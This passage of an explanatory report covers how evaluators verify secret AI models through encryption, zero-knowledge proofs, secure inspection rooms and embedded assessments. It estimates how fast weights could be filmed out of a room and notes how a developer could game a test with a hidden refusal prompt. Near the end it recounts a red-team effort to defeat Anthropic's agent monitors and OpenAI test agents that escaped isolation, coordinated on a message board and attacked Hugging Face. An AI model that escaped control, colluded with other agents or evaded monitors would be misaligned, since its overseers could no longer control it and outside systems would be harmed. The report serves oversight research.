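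Much of this gain came from better software, which will probably improve further. Adding GPUs helps less, because many bootstraps can't start until the previous one finishes. In tests by You and colleagues, Llama-3-8B ran only about four times as fast on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs as on one.

Chips built for homomorphic encryption offer less of a speed-up than their reputation suggests. Jayashankar and colleagues compared their eight B200s with published designs for such chips. The best design, a group of eight chips called Cinnamon, would be 4.4 times as fast on average, according to simulations. The designs can't run Llama-3-8B, because the model doesn't fit in their memory and they can't fetch data from the host computer during the computation. Even if a future chip could run this model 4.4 times as fast as the eight B200s, a prompt would take about ten seconds instead of 43, compared with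 0.02 seconds on one B200 without encryption.

Meanwhile, the models that evaluators most want to test have grown to hundreds of billions of weights or more, and they write much longer answers. Even another hundredfold speedup would only reduce the trillion-weight estimate to about 27 seconds per prompt. Encrypted evaluation of a leading model is therefore unlikely to become routine soon, although an evaluator might accept a long wait for a few short questions too sensitive to entrust to an enclave.

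The methods are already fast enough for small models, including some that matter for safety. Many developers use a separate classifier to block dangerous requests, and an evaluator may want to test it without revealing the test prompts. You et al. ran BERT-Base, which is a suitable size for such a classifier, in 4.94 seconds per input on eight H100s. At that speed, 1,000 secret prompts would take about 82 minutes.

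## Proving a test result without revealing the model

A developer can run a test on its own machines and attach a zero-knowledge proof that a particular secret model produced the result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's hardware. The developer does see the test questions. Encrypted computation can hide them, but it gives the evaluator no evidence about which model answered.

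### Fixing the model in advance

The method starts with a commitment, a short published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The simplest way to commit to a set of weights W is to append a long random number s and publish the hash, H(W ‖ s). If the developer later changes a single weight, the new hash won't match the published one.

The random number s stops outsiders from checking guesses about the weights against the hash. The small network in the first section has six weights. If each is a whole number from −3 to 3, there are only 117,649 possible networks, and if the hash didn't include s, a computer could quickly hash them all to find the match. A real model has too many weights to guess, but without s in the hash, someone with a leaked file could confirm that it was the committed model.

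A proven evaluation then takes five steps:

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The two sides fix the test, including the questions, the marking rule and any hidden instructions the model receives.
3. The developer runs the test and records the calculation.
4. The developer uses the record to produce a proof that the committed weights gave these answers.
5. The evaluator checks the proof against the commitment.

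The developer has to commit to a model before seeing the test questions. Otherwise it could train a version of the model on the answers and commit to that version.

### Freivalds' check

Checking a proof has to take much less work than running the model, or the evaluator would need a data centre. Most of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and a method by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds tests a claimed product C = AB without repeating the multiplication.

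Let A be the first layer of the small network, and let the columns of B be two requests, (1, 2) and (1, 1):

A has the rows (3, −1) and (1, 2)

B has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 1)

AB has the rows (1, 2) and (5, 3)

Suppose the developer claims that C has the rows (1, 2) and (5, 4), so the last number is wrong. The checker picks a random vector r, say (1, 1), and computes both sides:

A(Br) = A(2, 3) = (3, 8)

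Cr = (3, 9)

The results differ, so the claim is false. With r = (1, 0), both sides would have been (1, 5), and the checker would have missed the error because the column containing the error is multiplied by zero.

If each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the checker misses a wrong C at most half the time. This is because each wrong number in C is multiplied by one entry of r, and whatever the other entries are, at most one of that entry's two possible values makes the errors in that row of C cancel out. Twenty independent checks reduce the risk of missing an error to less than one in a million. Drawing each entry from 1,000 values instead of two reduces it to at most one in 1,000 with a single check.

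Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications. The check takes about 50 million because it multiplies a table by a vector only three times.

The developer must not know r before fixing C. If it knew r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C. Most proof systems therefore calculate the random numbers from a hash of what the developer has already committed to. The developer can still try many false claims, hoping that one produces an r that misses the error, so these systems need the chance of accepting a false claim to be much smaller than one in a million.

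A checker can also do much of the work in advance by multiplying the weights by a secret random vector and keeping only the result. *Maverick* (2026) uses this method to check answers from the open model Llama 4. The weights take about 400 GB, but the checker keeps only 3.3 GB, and the server does no extra work. The method would not suit a secret model, because most of the 3.3 GB is a table copied from the model, and anyone who sees the inputs and outputs of every product can solve for the weights.

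### Hiding the weights from the checker

In the example, the checker needed the weights to compute A(Br). A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer do this step instead and prove that it used the committed weights. One way to build such a proof is to use commitments that the checker can calculate with.

In a toy version, the developer commits to a number m by picking a random s and publishing the remainder when 2ᵐ × 3ˢ is divided by 23. The second row of A contains the weights 1 and 2. With s = 2 for the first and s = 3 for the second, the commitments are:

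2¹ × 3² = 18, remainder 18

2² × 3³ = 108, remainder 16

Either remainder could stand for any weight, given a suitable s, so the commitments alone reveal nothing about the weights. Since Br is (2, 3), the checker wants to know twice the first weight plus three times the second. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers hidden in them, so the checker computes 18² × 16³ and gets a remainder of 4. The developer reveals the total, 8, and the matching total for s, which is 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. The checker confirms that 2⁸ × 3¹³ also leaves a remainder of 4. The false C gave a total of 9 instead of 8, so the checker rejects it.

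To claim falsely that the total is 9, the developer would need a different s that also leaves 4. With numbers this small, the developer can find one (s = 6) by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find one.

The checker still learns from the total that 2c + 3d = 8, where c and d are the two weights. A second check with a different vector would reveal both weights. A full zero-knowledge proof therefore hides the totals too, by mixing in random numbers that the developer has also committed to.

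The rest of the model needs other techniques. For max(0, …), the developer can prove that each input-output pair appears in a public table, which contains (−1, 0) and (5, 5) but not (−1, 3). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 700 billion of these lookups for one run of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights.

### From nanoGPT to 400 billion weights

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first complete demonstration of a way to prove evaluation results that worked for many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a short proof that the developer can publish once for anyone to check. The paper's software turned a model into a long list of equations and proved that the committed weights satisfied them.

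Proving each token from nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 weights, took 46 minutes, and the developer needed a 219 GB key file. At that speed, proving the results of a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days.

South and colleagues also examined what to publish. Publishing a bundle of separate proofs is easiest, but it reveals the model's answers, which someone could use to train an imitation. An extra proof of the total score can keep the answers private, but then the evaluator can't check them for other problems, such as a face-recognition system that scores well overall but makes more mistakes with some groups of people.

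zkLLM, another system from 2024, was designed for language models and handled up to 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025) gives its times for LLaMA-2-13B as 986 seconds to create the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one run of the model.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds on one H100 when it proves many requests together.

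The table compares the main systems. Its zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and its zkGPT figures come from *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 2,781 s per token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s |
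| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | Under 25 s | 0.1 MB | Not given |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 59 s per 1,024 tokens, or 9 s each in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17–21 s |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model completely. A single test of 1,000 questions would stay below that number, but Solberg recommends the system only for open models. Sable's advantage is that each proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the point where the model stops. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely token after a given text.

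Each answer in a multiple-choice test needs only one token. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 answers to questions of up to 1,024 tokens would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. The encrypted test of the same length in the previous section took about six hours on eight GPUs, with a model about one-fiftieth the size. Proofs are faster because the developer works on its own data unencrypted.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights before the test. Generating the proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. This is manageable for a short test but requires a lot of GPU time for one with long answers. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, which rules out most tests of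 reasoning models and agents.

The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Pogorelec points out that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might still differ, and that the program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. The lack of verification for that program matters more to the developer than to the evaluator. A false result would still have to pass the checking program, but a fault in the proving program could leak the weights, because it adds the random numbers that hide them.

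### The effect of rounding to whole numbers

These systems don't prove the calculation that a model normally performs. Models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs change the order depending on how many requests they process together, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers.

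A proof needs one exact answer, so developers convert the model to whole numbers. The rounding can change the model's decisions. Suppose a chatbot answers a request only when 0.26x₁ − 0.25x₂ is above zero, and both inputs are 10. The score is 0.1, so it answers. If the developer stores each weight as a whole number of tenths, both weights become 3, the score is zero and the chatbot refuses.

Real conversions are much finer, but the differences are still noticeable. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B and the usual 16-bit version agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

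Test scores change much less, so many of these disagreements probably involve tokens that were almost equally likely. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg found that the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on the multiple-choice test MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. An evaluator could accept such a gap when measuring general ability, but not necessarily when looking for rare failures, because a jailbreak that depends on a narrow margin may work on only one version. The evaluator can check for this by running the same prompts on both.

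### Cheaper checks

An evaluator may not need mathematical certainty about every answer. Enclave attestation takes much less computing time than a mathematical proof, but the checker has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine.

Recomputing a random sample of test answers can expose widespread substitution of another model, and it needs no special hardware. Suppose a developer used a safer model for 100 of 1,000 answers. A checker who recomputes 50 randomly chosen answers has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of those 100. If the developer changed only one answer, the chance of including it falls to 5%.

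To rerun anything, the checker needs the weights, the full prompts and the random seed that determined the model's choices. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have these. An outside evaluator usually doesn't either, so the rerun would have to take place on a machine that both sides trust. Floating-point differences also make honest reruns produce different results. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Roy Rinberg, one of FlashProve's developers, presented a prototype in May 2026 that overcomes this problem.

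Activation fingerprints make it easier to compare a rerun with the original. *TOPLOC* records a compact summary of the activations that stays similar when the activations are similar. It can therefore allow for rounding, unlike an ordinary hash, which changes completely when one digit changes. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each need about 0.8 MB. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even when the checker used a different type of GPU. Checking is faster than generating the text, but the checker still needs the weights.

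A developer might also design a substitute model to imitate the fingerprints. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed an auditing method called CommitLLM for open models, warns that statistical fingerprints can fail against deliberate deception.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the developer commits to every intermediate number in the calculation and the checker asks to see a few randomly chosen parts. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4, compared with minutes for a zkLLM proof. But each proof, about 3.4 MB, contains real weights and activations, so a developer could allow only a limited number of checks on a secret model.

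| Check | What the checker must hold | What the checker must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment and the proof | The mathematics and the checking program | High cost; proves a rounded version of the model |
| Enclave attestation | The signed report and the expected measurements | The chip maker and the machine's host | Physical attacks |
| Recomputing a sample | Weights, prompts and random seed | The machine that does the rerun | Misses rare changes |
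| Activation fingerprints | Weights, text and fingerprints | That no substitute imitates the fingerprints | Deliberate imitation |
| Opening random parts | The commitment and the opened parts | That the opened parts are typical of the rest | Reveals some weights |

### A valid proof of a poor test

South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, a proof can show that a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but if those requests were easy to recognise as dangerous, the score is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a skilled attacker.

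The developer can also choose which results to prove. It could commit to 20 versions of a model, test them all privately and publish only the best result. To prevent this, the evaluator can record one commitment before sending any questions and insist on a result for that model, whatever the score.

The developer normally sees the questions, because it runs the test. South and colleagues suggest publishing only a hash of a private question set, which would let a company prove that its new model beats its old one on the same hidden test. The company would still see the questions, though, and outsiders can't judge a score on a test they know nothing about. Unless an enclave or encryption hides the questions from the developer, the evaluator should not reuse a set after the developer has received it.

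### Linking the tested model to the one customers use

After a proven test, evaluators know that a model with certain properties exists, but the developer could still sell a different one. According to *NanoZK* (2026), only contracts currently deter a provider from secretly substituting a cheaper model. The developer can rule out a substitution by proving that its answers to customers come from the weights it committed to for the test. Everyone has to see the same published commitment, or the developer could show evaluators one commitment and customers another.

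Proving every answer would take too much computing for a large service. South and colleagues propose that the provider answer normally, keep a record and produce a proof only when someone challenges an answer. If a proof takes 80 times as much computing as the answer, proving one answer in 10,000 adds 0.8% to the total. If 5% of answers come from a substitute model, 100 random challenges have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. A provider that gave the substitute to only a handful of customers would probably escape detection, unless those customers made challenges themselves. The provider also must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove.

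The commitment has to cover more than the weights. A developer can pass a safety test by adding a hidden prompt that tells the model to refuse certain topics, then remove the prompt for customers without changing the weights. Song's design therefore also commits the provider to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing tokens.

Rounding causes more trouble when proving answers served to customers than when proving a test result. If a provider serves the 16-bit model but proves the whole-number version, some honest answers will fail the challenge. At a disagreement rate of 6.8% per token, fewer than one in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would match throughout. A model's own answers are more predictable than Wikipedia text, so more would probably match in practice, but failures would still be common. Solberg's solution is to serve customers the whole-number version, which removes the mismatch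 but reduces accuracy somewhat. FlashProve has an optional, looser check that doesn't require each token to be the model's first choice, but loosening the check makes it easier for a slightly altered model to pass.

Song, an independent researcher, instead proves that randomly chosen steps of the ordinary floating-point calculation are correct to within rounding error. The provider can keep its normal software, but the guarantee is weak. At the default setting of 315 samples, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

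## Secure rooms for on-site inspection

A developer can invite an evaluator into a supervised room with a terminal connected to the model. There the evaluator can read any activation, compute any gradient and fine-tune the weights, but nothing leaves the room until someone has checked it. Enclaves, restricted interfaces and cryptographic proofs instead let the evaluator work remotely.

No AI company appears to have published rules for such a room. US courts have done so for similar rooms, because a company in a lawsuit often has to show its secret source code to the other side's experts.

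### A day in the room

Suppose an evaluator, Clara, wants to fine-tune a model to find out whether it has hidden knowledge about making toxins. Vetting starts weeks before her visit. One guide for this vetting is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a template that the parties to a case can adapt. The party that hires an expert must disclose the expert's CV, current employer and everyone who has paid for the expert's work in the field over the past five years. The owner of the code then has 14 days to object. If the two parties still disagree, a judge can decide, and the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for access.

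Clara also sends her software in advance. In a lawsuit over Toyota cars that accelerated unexpectedly, the *Case Protective Order* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2011) gave the carmaker five business days to object to each analysis tool. If nobody objected, a neutral administrator loaded the tool while both sides were present.

On the day of the inspection, Clara shows identification, signs a log and hands over her phone, watch and bag. OpenAI agreed to similar rules in 2024, when a group of authors won the right to inspect its training data at its San Francisco office. Visitors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Futurism reported that they could not bring in their own electronics.

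Clara's terminal has a screen and a keyboard but no internet connection and no working ports. A cable links it to GPUs that hold a copy of the model. Software records her commands, and a supervisor watches through a window. The Californian template lets the code's owner watch reviewers, but only to ensure that nobody records, copies or transmits the code. Clara's supervisor needs the same limit, because reading her screen would reveal her test questions. The command log would also reveal them, so a neutral administrator should keep it and show the developer only the entries that suggest copying.

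The inspector takes notes in a bound notebook with numbered pages, as the Toyota order required, so a missing page is easy to spot. OpenAI's rules also allowed typed notes on a computer provided for the purpose, but prohibited copying training data into them.

At the end of the day, Clara asks to take a table of scores and 20 short transcripts out of the room. A checker checks them for weights, trade secrets and dangerous instructions, releases the table and holds back two transcripts for a second opinion. The administrator deletes the fine-tuned copy of the model, or locks it away if Clara needs it the next day. Her notebook goes into a safe, and she signs out and collects her phone.

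### Reading rooms and locked-down laptops

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed secure reading rooms for AI audits after the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. They feared that developers would respond to leaks by giving auditors only API access, which protects the weights but makes audits shallow. Their model is the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room where the US government handles some of its most secret intelligence. Visitors give up their phones and belongings, the walls block sound and radio signals, staff search for hidden devices, and armed guards protect the site, so auditors can work as they wish inside.

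They also suggest a less strict option, a laptop that does little more than log the user in and open a connection to the developer's research system. It has no USB port, printer connection or video output. The developer can monitor how the auditor uses it and lock it remotely if something looks wrong. The auditor doesn't have to travel, but the developer can't search them for a camera.

Casper and colleagues also recommend hosting auditors on the developer's site. They expect this to be more flexible and efficient than an API, with less risk that the model leaks. But they doubt that developers could get visitors to follow security rules as reliably as employees do unless there were some outside legal structure. Financial auditing has such a structure, with confidentiality clauses, agreed terms for each job and laws against conflicts of interest.

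*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that remote access often exposes login details over the internet. An evaluator working at a terminal on the developer's site doesn't need a login that works from outside.

### What a visitor could carry out

A 1 TB model written in hexadecimal, with two characters for each byte, is two trillion characters long. A visitor copying one character a second, day and night, would need about 63,000 years. Other methods are much faster. The table also gives times for the 144 GB version that the strongest compression described earlier might produce.

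| Method | 1 TB | 144 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by hand, one character a second | 63,000 years | 9,100 years |
| Filming plain text, 10,000 characters a second | 6.3 years | 11 months |
| Filming dense patterns on the screen | 6 days | 21 hours |
| Copying to a flash drive at 400 MB a second | 42 minutes | 6 minutes |

The third row covers a hypothetical program that turns the weights into black and white squares, each four pixels wide, and fills a high-resolution screen with a new pattern 30 times a second. A hidden camera that could read every square would capture about 1.9 MB a second. The developer can slow this down greatly by restricting the terminal to text and limiting how often the screen changes. These limits matter even more for a laptop, because its user can set up a camera at home without hiding it.

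The room therefore protects the weights well if searches find devices and nobody can reach a cable or port. A dishonest administrator is harder to stop, because they may be able to copy the weights from the GPUs without entering the room.

Ideas are much easier to take out of a secure room than weights. A visitor could fit the number of layers, the mix of training data and a trick that halves the cost of training on a page of notes, or memorise them all. The room also can't stop someone from remembering a new jailbreak.

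Courts restrict what reviewers can do after an inspection because reviewers remember what they saw. The Californian template includes an optional ban on helping anyone obtain patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. The Toyota order barred reviewers from using what they had learned in any other dispute. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor.

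### Rules in other industries

Several industries already let outsiders examine material that they must not freely copy.

| Setting | What may come in | What may leave | Who checks | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code review in US patent cases | Approved experts, often without phones | Notes and limited printouts for court papers | The code's owner, with a judge for disputes | Fights over notes, printing and experts |
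| Research data centres | Trained researchers with approved projects | Results that don't identify anyone | The centre's staff | Delays, and risks from combining several tables |
| Huawei's evaluation centre in the UK | Security-cleared staff, with Huawei's code and equipment | Findings for telecoms companies and the government | An oversight board led by a government agency | Staff couldn't match the code to the software in use |
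| European Central Bank inspections | Inspectors, who get read-only access to systems | Copies of records and a report | The central bank, under legal secrecy rules | Too few of its own inspectors |
| US rooms for classified information | Cleared staff and escorted visitors, without personal devices | Only authorised material | Security officers | Copying by trusted insiders |

The Californian template allows source code to be inspected only on a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or other computers. Reviewers can ask for paper copies of short passages they need for court documents, but not as a more convenient way to read the code. In *Firmware Forensics*, Barr describes similar rules as common practice and adds that source code owners tend to resist inspection strenuously.

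After a court orders an inspection, the two sides may still fight over the details. In a 2013 dispute summarised in eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court banned phones, made reviewers use an encrypted computer supplied by Apple, even for their notes, and refused to let them make electronic copies of the code. An evaluator who takes notes on the developer's computer has to trust the developer not to read them. In a 2012 law-review article, Lydia Pallas Loren and Andy Johnson-Laird argued that some orders of this kind had become too protective. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* lists restrictions covered in the article, including handwritten notes only, supervisors in the room and limits on studying code elsewhere.

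The Toyota case is the best evidence that people can do serious technical work under such rules. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, spent more than 20 months reviewing code from cars built between about 2002 and 2010. He worked in one of five cubicles in a room the size of a hotel room, which he places in Maryland. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported that guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out, or wore a belt or watch. Barr's 800-page report described many faults in the software, including some that could disable its safety mechanisms. But an AI developer may release several new models in 20 months.

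Statistical agencies have the most experience in checking what researchers take out of a secure room. Many of their research data centres follow the Five Safes: safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. The agency approves the project, trains the researcher, controls the room, removes names from the data and checks the results. For example, a checker would reject a table showing the average income of three doctors in a village, because two of them could pool their incomes and use the average to work out the third's. A common rule of thumb is that every figure must be based on at least ten people.

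AI evaluators have no equivalent rule. A statistical checker can count the people behind an average, but nobody can tell by looking at a long list of decimals whether the last digits encode model weights. Human checking works best for short texts and rounded totals. Other outputs need automatic limits on how much data can leave the room.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, England, in 2010 to look for security flaws in equipment for British phone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. An oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, supervised the work. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the country had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment, partly because the centre couldn't confirm that the source code it had examined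 had produced the software running on the networks.

An AI evaluator in a secure room faces the same problem, because the model on the terminal may differ from the one customers use. Clara could hash the weights in the room and watch an engineer do the same on one of the developer's public servers. Matching hashes would be better evidence than the developer's word, though the developer still controls both machines. The Huawei centre also shows that a company can pay for its own inspection and still receive a critical report, if someone independent oversees the work.

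Banks have much less control over their inspectors than AI companies do. According to Charnock and colleagues, banks must give teams from the European Central Bank a lockable room, individual workstations and read-only access to relevant systems. EU law also lets inspectors take copies of records, and a bank can't simply refuse an inspection. Copying is less suitable for model weights than for bank records, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Legal powers are also of little use without enough inspectors, and in 2016 the European Court of Auditors criticised the central bank for having too few of its own staff on inspection teams.

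Rooms for classified information have the strictest entry rules, but their best-known failures involve people who were allowed inside. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of files onto a rewritable disc labelled as a Lady Gaga album. In 2022 superiors caught Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, taking notes on classified intelligence, but he kept his access and went on leaking secrets online. AI developers should therefore check the people who run a secure room as carefully as its visitors, and act on the first warning.

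### What AI evaluators need

An AI evaluation needs much more equipment than a source-code review. One offline desktop can hold all the code in a car, but the largest models need several GPU machines, especially for fine-tuning. The secure area therefore has to include part of a data centre, the cables connecting the machines, and the people who maintain them.

Evaluators also change their code constantly. If every new version counted as a new tool under the Toyota order, ten revisions in a row could take 50 business days to approve. It would be more practical to check the original software for malicious code and then let evaluators change it freely inside the room. The host can allow this because the programs cannot send anything out. This is a major advantage over the double-blind tests in enclaves, where both sides had to approve code before it could run. However, the GPUs must be separate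 from the developer's other systems so that neither a faulty program nor the model itself can reach those systems.

Working offline also takes away tools that evaluators rely on. Many evaluators now use AI assistants to write code and sort through transcripts, and these assistants usually run on outside servers. The host could install an assistant in the room, but if the developer supplied it, the evaluators would be relying on the developer to help find faults in its own model.

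Repeated runs produce far more text than a person can check. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 17 working days to read 1,000 transcripts of 2,000 words each. So evaluators would have to do most of their analysis inside the room and take out only totals and a few examples. If they later noticed a mistake, they would have to go back to the room to look at the rest.

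### Who runs the room

The developer is the simplest host because it already has the weights and the GPUs. But it also controls the cameras, the terminal and the logs, and could use them to read the test questions. The evaluator could bring its own keyboard and screen, which the developer would inspect, but the questions would still reach the developer's GPUs in readable form. A developer's room is therefore good for exploratory work on a model's internals but poorly suited to questions that must stay secret.

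The developer may also decide who can enter. In a lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other newspapers, OpenAI tried to stop one of the newspapers' experts from seeing confidential documents because he worked for another AI company. A judge ruled in April 2025 that OpenAI had failed to show that his employer was a meaningful competitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025). In a voluntary evaluation, no one can overrule the developer unless the contract names someone to settle disputes.

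A government can provide guards, security clearances and legal penalties for leaks. International nuclear inspections are another precedent for official access. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, according to Casper and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues add that these inspectors can visit only agreed points within a site, and that the inspected country must consent to each inspector and may send someone to accompany them. AI developers might want similar rights. They might also worry that a government with a copy of the weights would use the model for its own purposes, especially if the developer is based in another country.

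OpenAI has already sent the weights of a closed model, o3, to a secure government site. In May 2025 a company representative took them to Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases with armed security, according to a report quoted by van der Weij. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August the model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. The laboratory wanted the model for national security research, and there is no public evidence that outside evaluators have examined the weights there.

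Lawsuits against OpenAI have produced rules for securely inspecting its source code and training data, but no secure inspection of a model. In The New York Times' case, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). In a separate lawsuit by authors, a judge adopted similar rules for the training data, as Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported. But when The New York Times wanted to inspect the model itself, OpenAI offered a limited number of API queries and charged retail prices for more, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024). There is no public record of outside evaluators using a secure room to examine the weights of a closed model.

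A neutral organisation can protect both sides' secrets, as in the Toyota room. The administrator and the guards came from separate companies. Both sides could inspect the equipment, and the order required another neutral party to test it. Toyota couldn't see the reviewers' work, but it had up to ten business days to check their final report before it left the building.

For AI, the neutral host would need a copy of the weights and enough GPUs to run them. If it only provided a terminal connected to the developer's servers, the developer could read the questions. A separate copy avoids this but gives thieves another target. Running the model in an enclave inside the neutral room would help, because the guards could stop people from attaching an interposer to the machine.

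Nobody seems to have published what a secure room for AI would cost. Volkov and colleagues believe that rooms in universities and AI hubs could easily be worth the money, and suggest sharing existing SCIFs or setting up temporary ones. They leave to later work both the calculation and the question of whether auditors would lose 20% of their productivity or most of it.

The room in the Toyota order was open for two shifts on weekdays. If each shift lasted eight hours and needed one administrator and one guard, staffing the room would take 160 hours a week, or four full-time jobs, not counting the time spent checking results. That expense is small for a leading AI company but large for a small evaluator. The GPUs could easily cost more than the staff, especially if the GPUs sit idle between visits.

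## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

A secure room suits an evaluator who wants to study one model. It is less useful for finding out how a company uses its models, who monitors them and what happens after an alarm. An embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside the company, covers these questions too. The evaluators have much the same access as employees and usually work in the company's offices. They can test live systems, read internal documents and question staff.

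A developer might claim that it reviews every serious alert about its own AI agents within a day. In a secure room, an evaluator could test whether sample transcripts trigger alerts. An embedded evaluator could also look through the alert queue, read records of past incidents and ask the engineers on duty how long a review usually takes. If these sources conflict, the evaluator can investigate the discrepancy.

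An evaluator who reviews company documents has less to compare. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR other material and an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR could judge the reasoning and the redactions, but Anthropic had written the report. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive concedes the same limit in the company's own publications: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

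### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor and restrict the company's own AI agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and employees answered his questions and commented on his work throughout. Charnock and colleagues, who published a detailed proposal for such embedded assessments in September 2026, call Rein's the first at a leading AI developer.

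Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company fixed one of them within 24 hours. He wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted copy. A short public post appeared in March and a longer account in May, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR didn't need the four companies' approval to publish that report, although it omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

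METR does not mention any access to model weights or activations at Anthropic. Rein attacked the systems around the models and tested the models themselves by giving them tasks.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

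The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On that visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. They received the full record of the message board, some 1.2 million entries, late on the last day. They told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August.

This time they checked whether the set of transcripts was complete by taking random messages from the board and searching for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the board. On a final visit on 15 and 16 August,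 the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely agent. They had reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all.

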